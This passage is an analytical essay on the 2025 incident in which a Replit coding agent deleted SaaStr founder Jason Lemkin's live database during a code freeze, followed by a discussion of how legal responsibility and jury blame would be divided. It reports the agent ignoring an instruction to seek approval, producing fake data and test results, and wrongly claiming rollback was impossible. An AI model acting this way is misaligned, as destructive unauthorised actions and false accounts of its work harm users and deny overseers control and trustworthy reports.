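In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin suffered the loss even though he had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) quotes his instruction to "always show all proposed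 changes before implementing".

According to the AI Incident Database, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that the user could not roll the database back. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

| | What they had set | What they could have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin | A freeze and a rule to show changes first, both as instructions to the model | Kept live data out of the trial |
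| Replit | Access from the agent's development work to the live database | Separated the two |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and NDTV quotes him as saying that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. SFist also mentions better rollback. These changes enforced the limit outside the model, so the agent could not ignore it.

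The argument from choice counts only a little against Lemkin. He used an experimental tool on data he cared about and acknowledged, in a post quoted by The Stack, that it was "a tool, with flaws like every tool". But he had chosen a low level of autonomy, so Replit could hardly claim that he had opted in to an agent that deleted things without asking. If responsibility requires control, most of it falls on Replit, because Replit could have prevented the deletion with a change it began making within days, and nothing Lemkin typed could have guaranteed that.

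Some of the blame went to Lemkin anyway. The Stack's headline attributed the deletion to the "vibe coding" chief executive rather than the agent, which is close to what Elish describes. Jurors might have blamed him too. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' invented cases, an AI deleted business data and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Once the jurors could no longer blame the AI, they assigned the victim 41 per cent of the fault on average. Lemkin had no such warnings, as far as the reports show, but a company in Replit's position would surely ask a jury why he had no separate copy.

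The newer laws would have helped him only in part. California's ban on blaming the AI came into force five months later, and it would still have let Replit argue that he had been careless. The EU directive would not have covered a business database. His claim would have depended mainly on his contract with Replit and on ordinary negligence law.

If Lemkin had instead selected a mode called "Full access", the deletion would have been much closer to a risk he had accepted. That would not apply to the fake data and the false claim about rollback, because the name doesn't imply that the agent might mislead its user about the damage.
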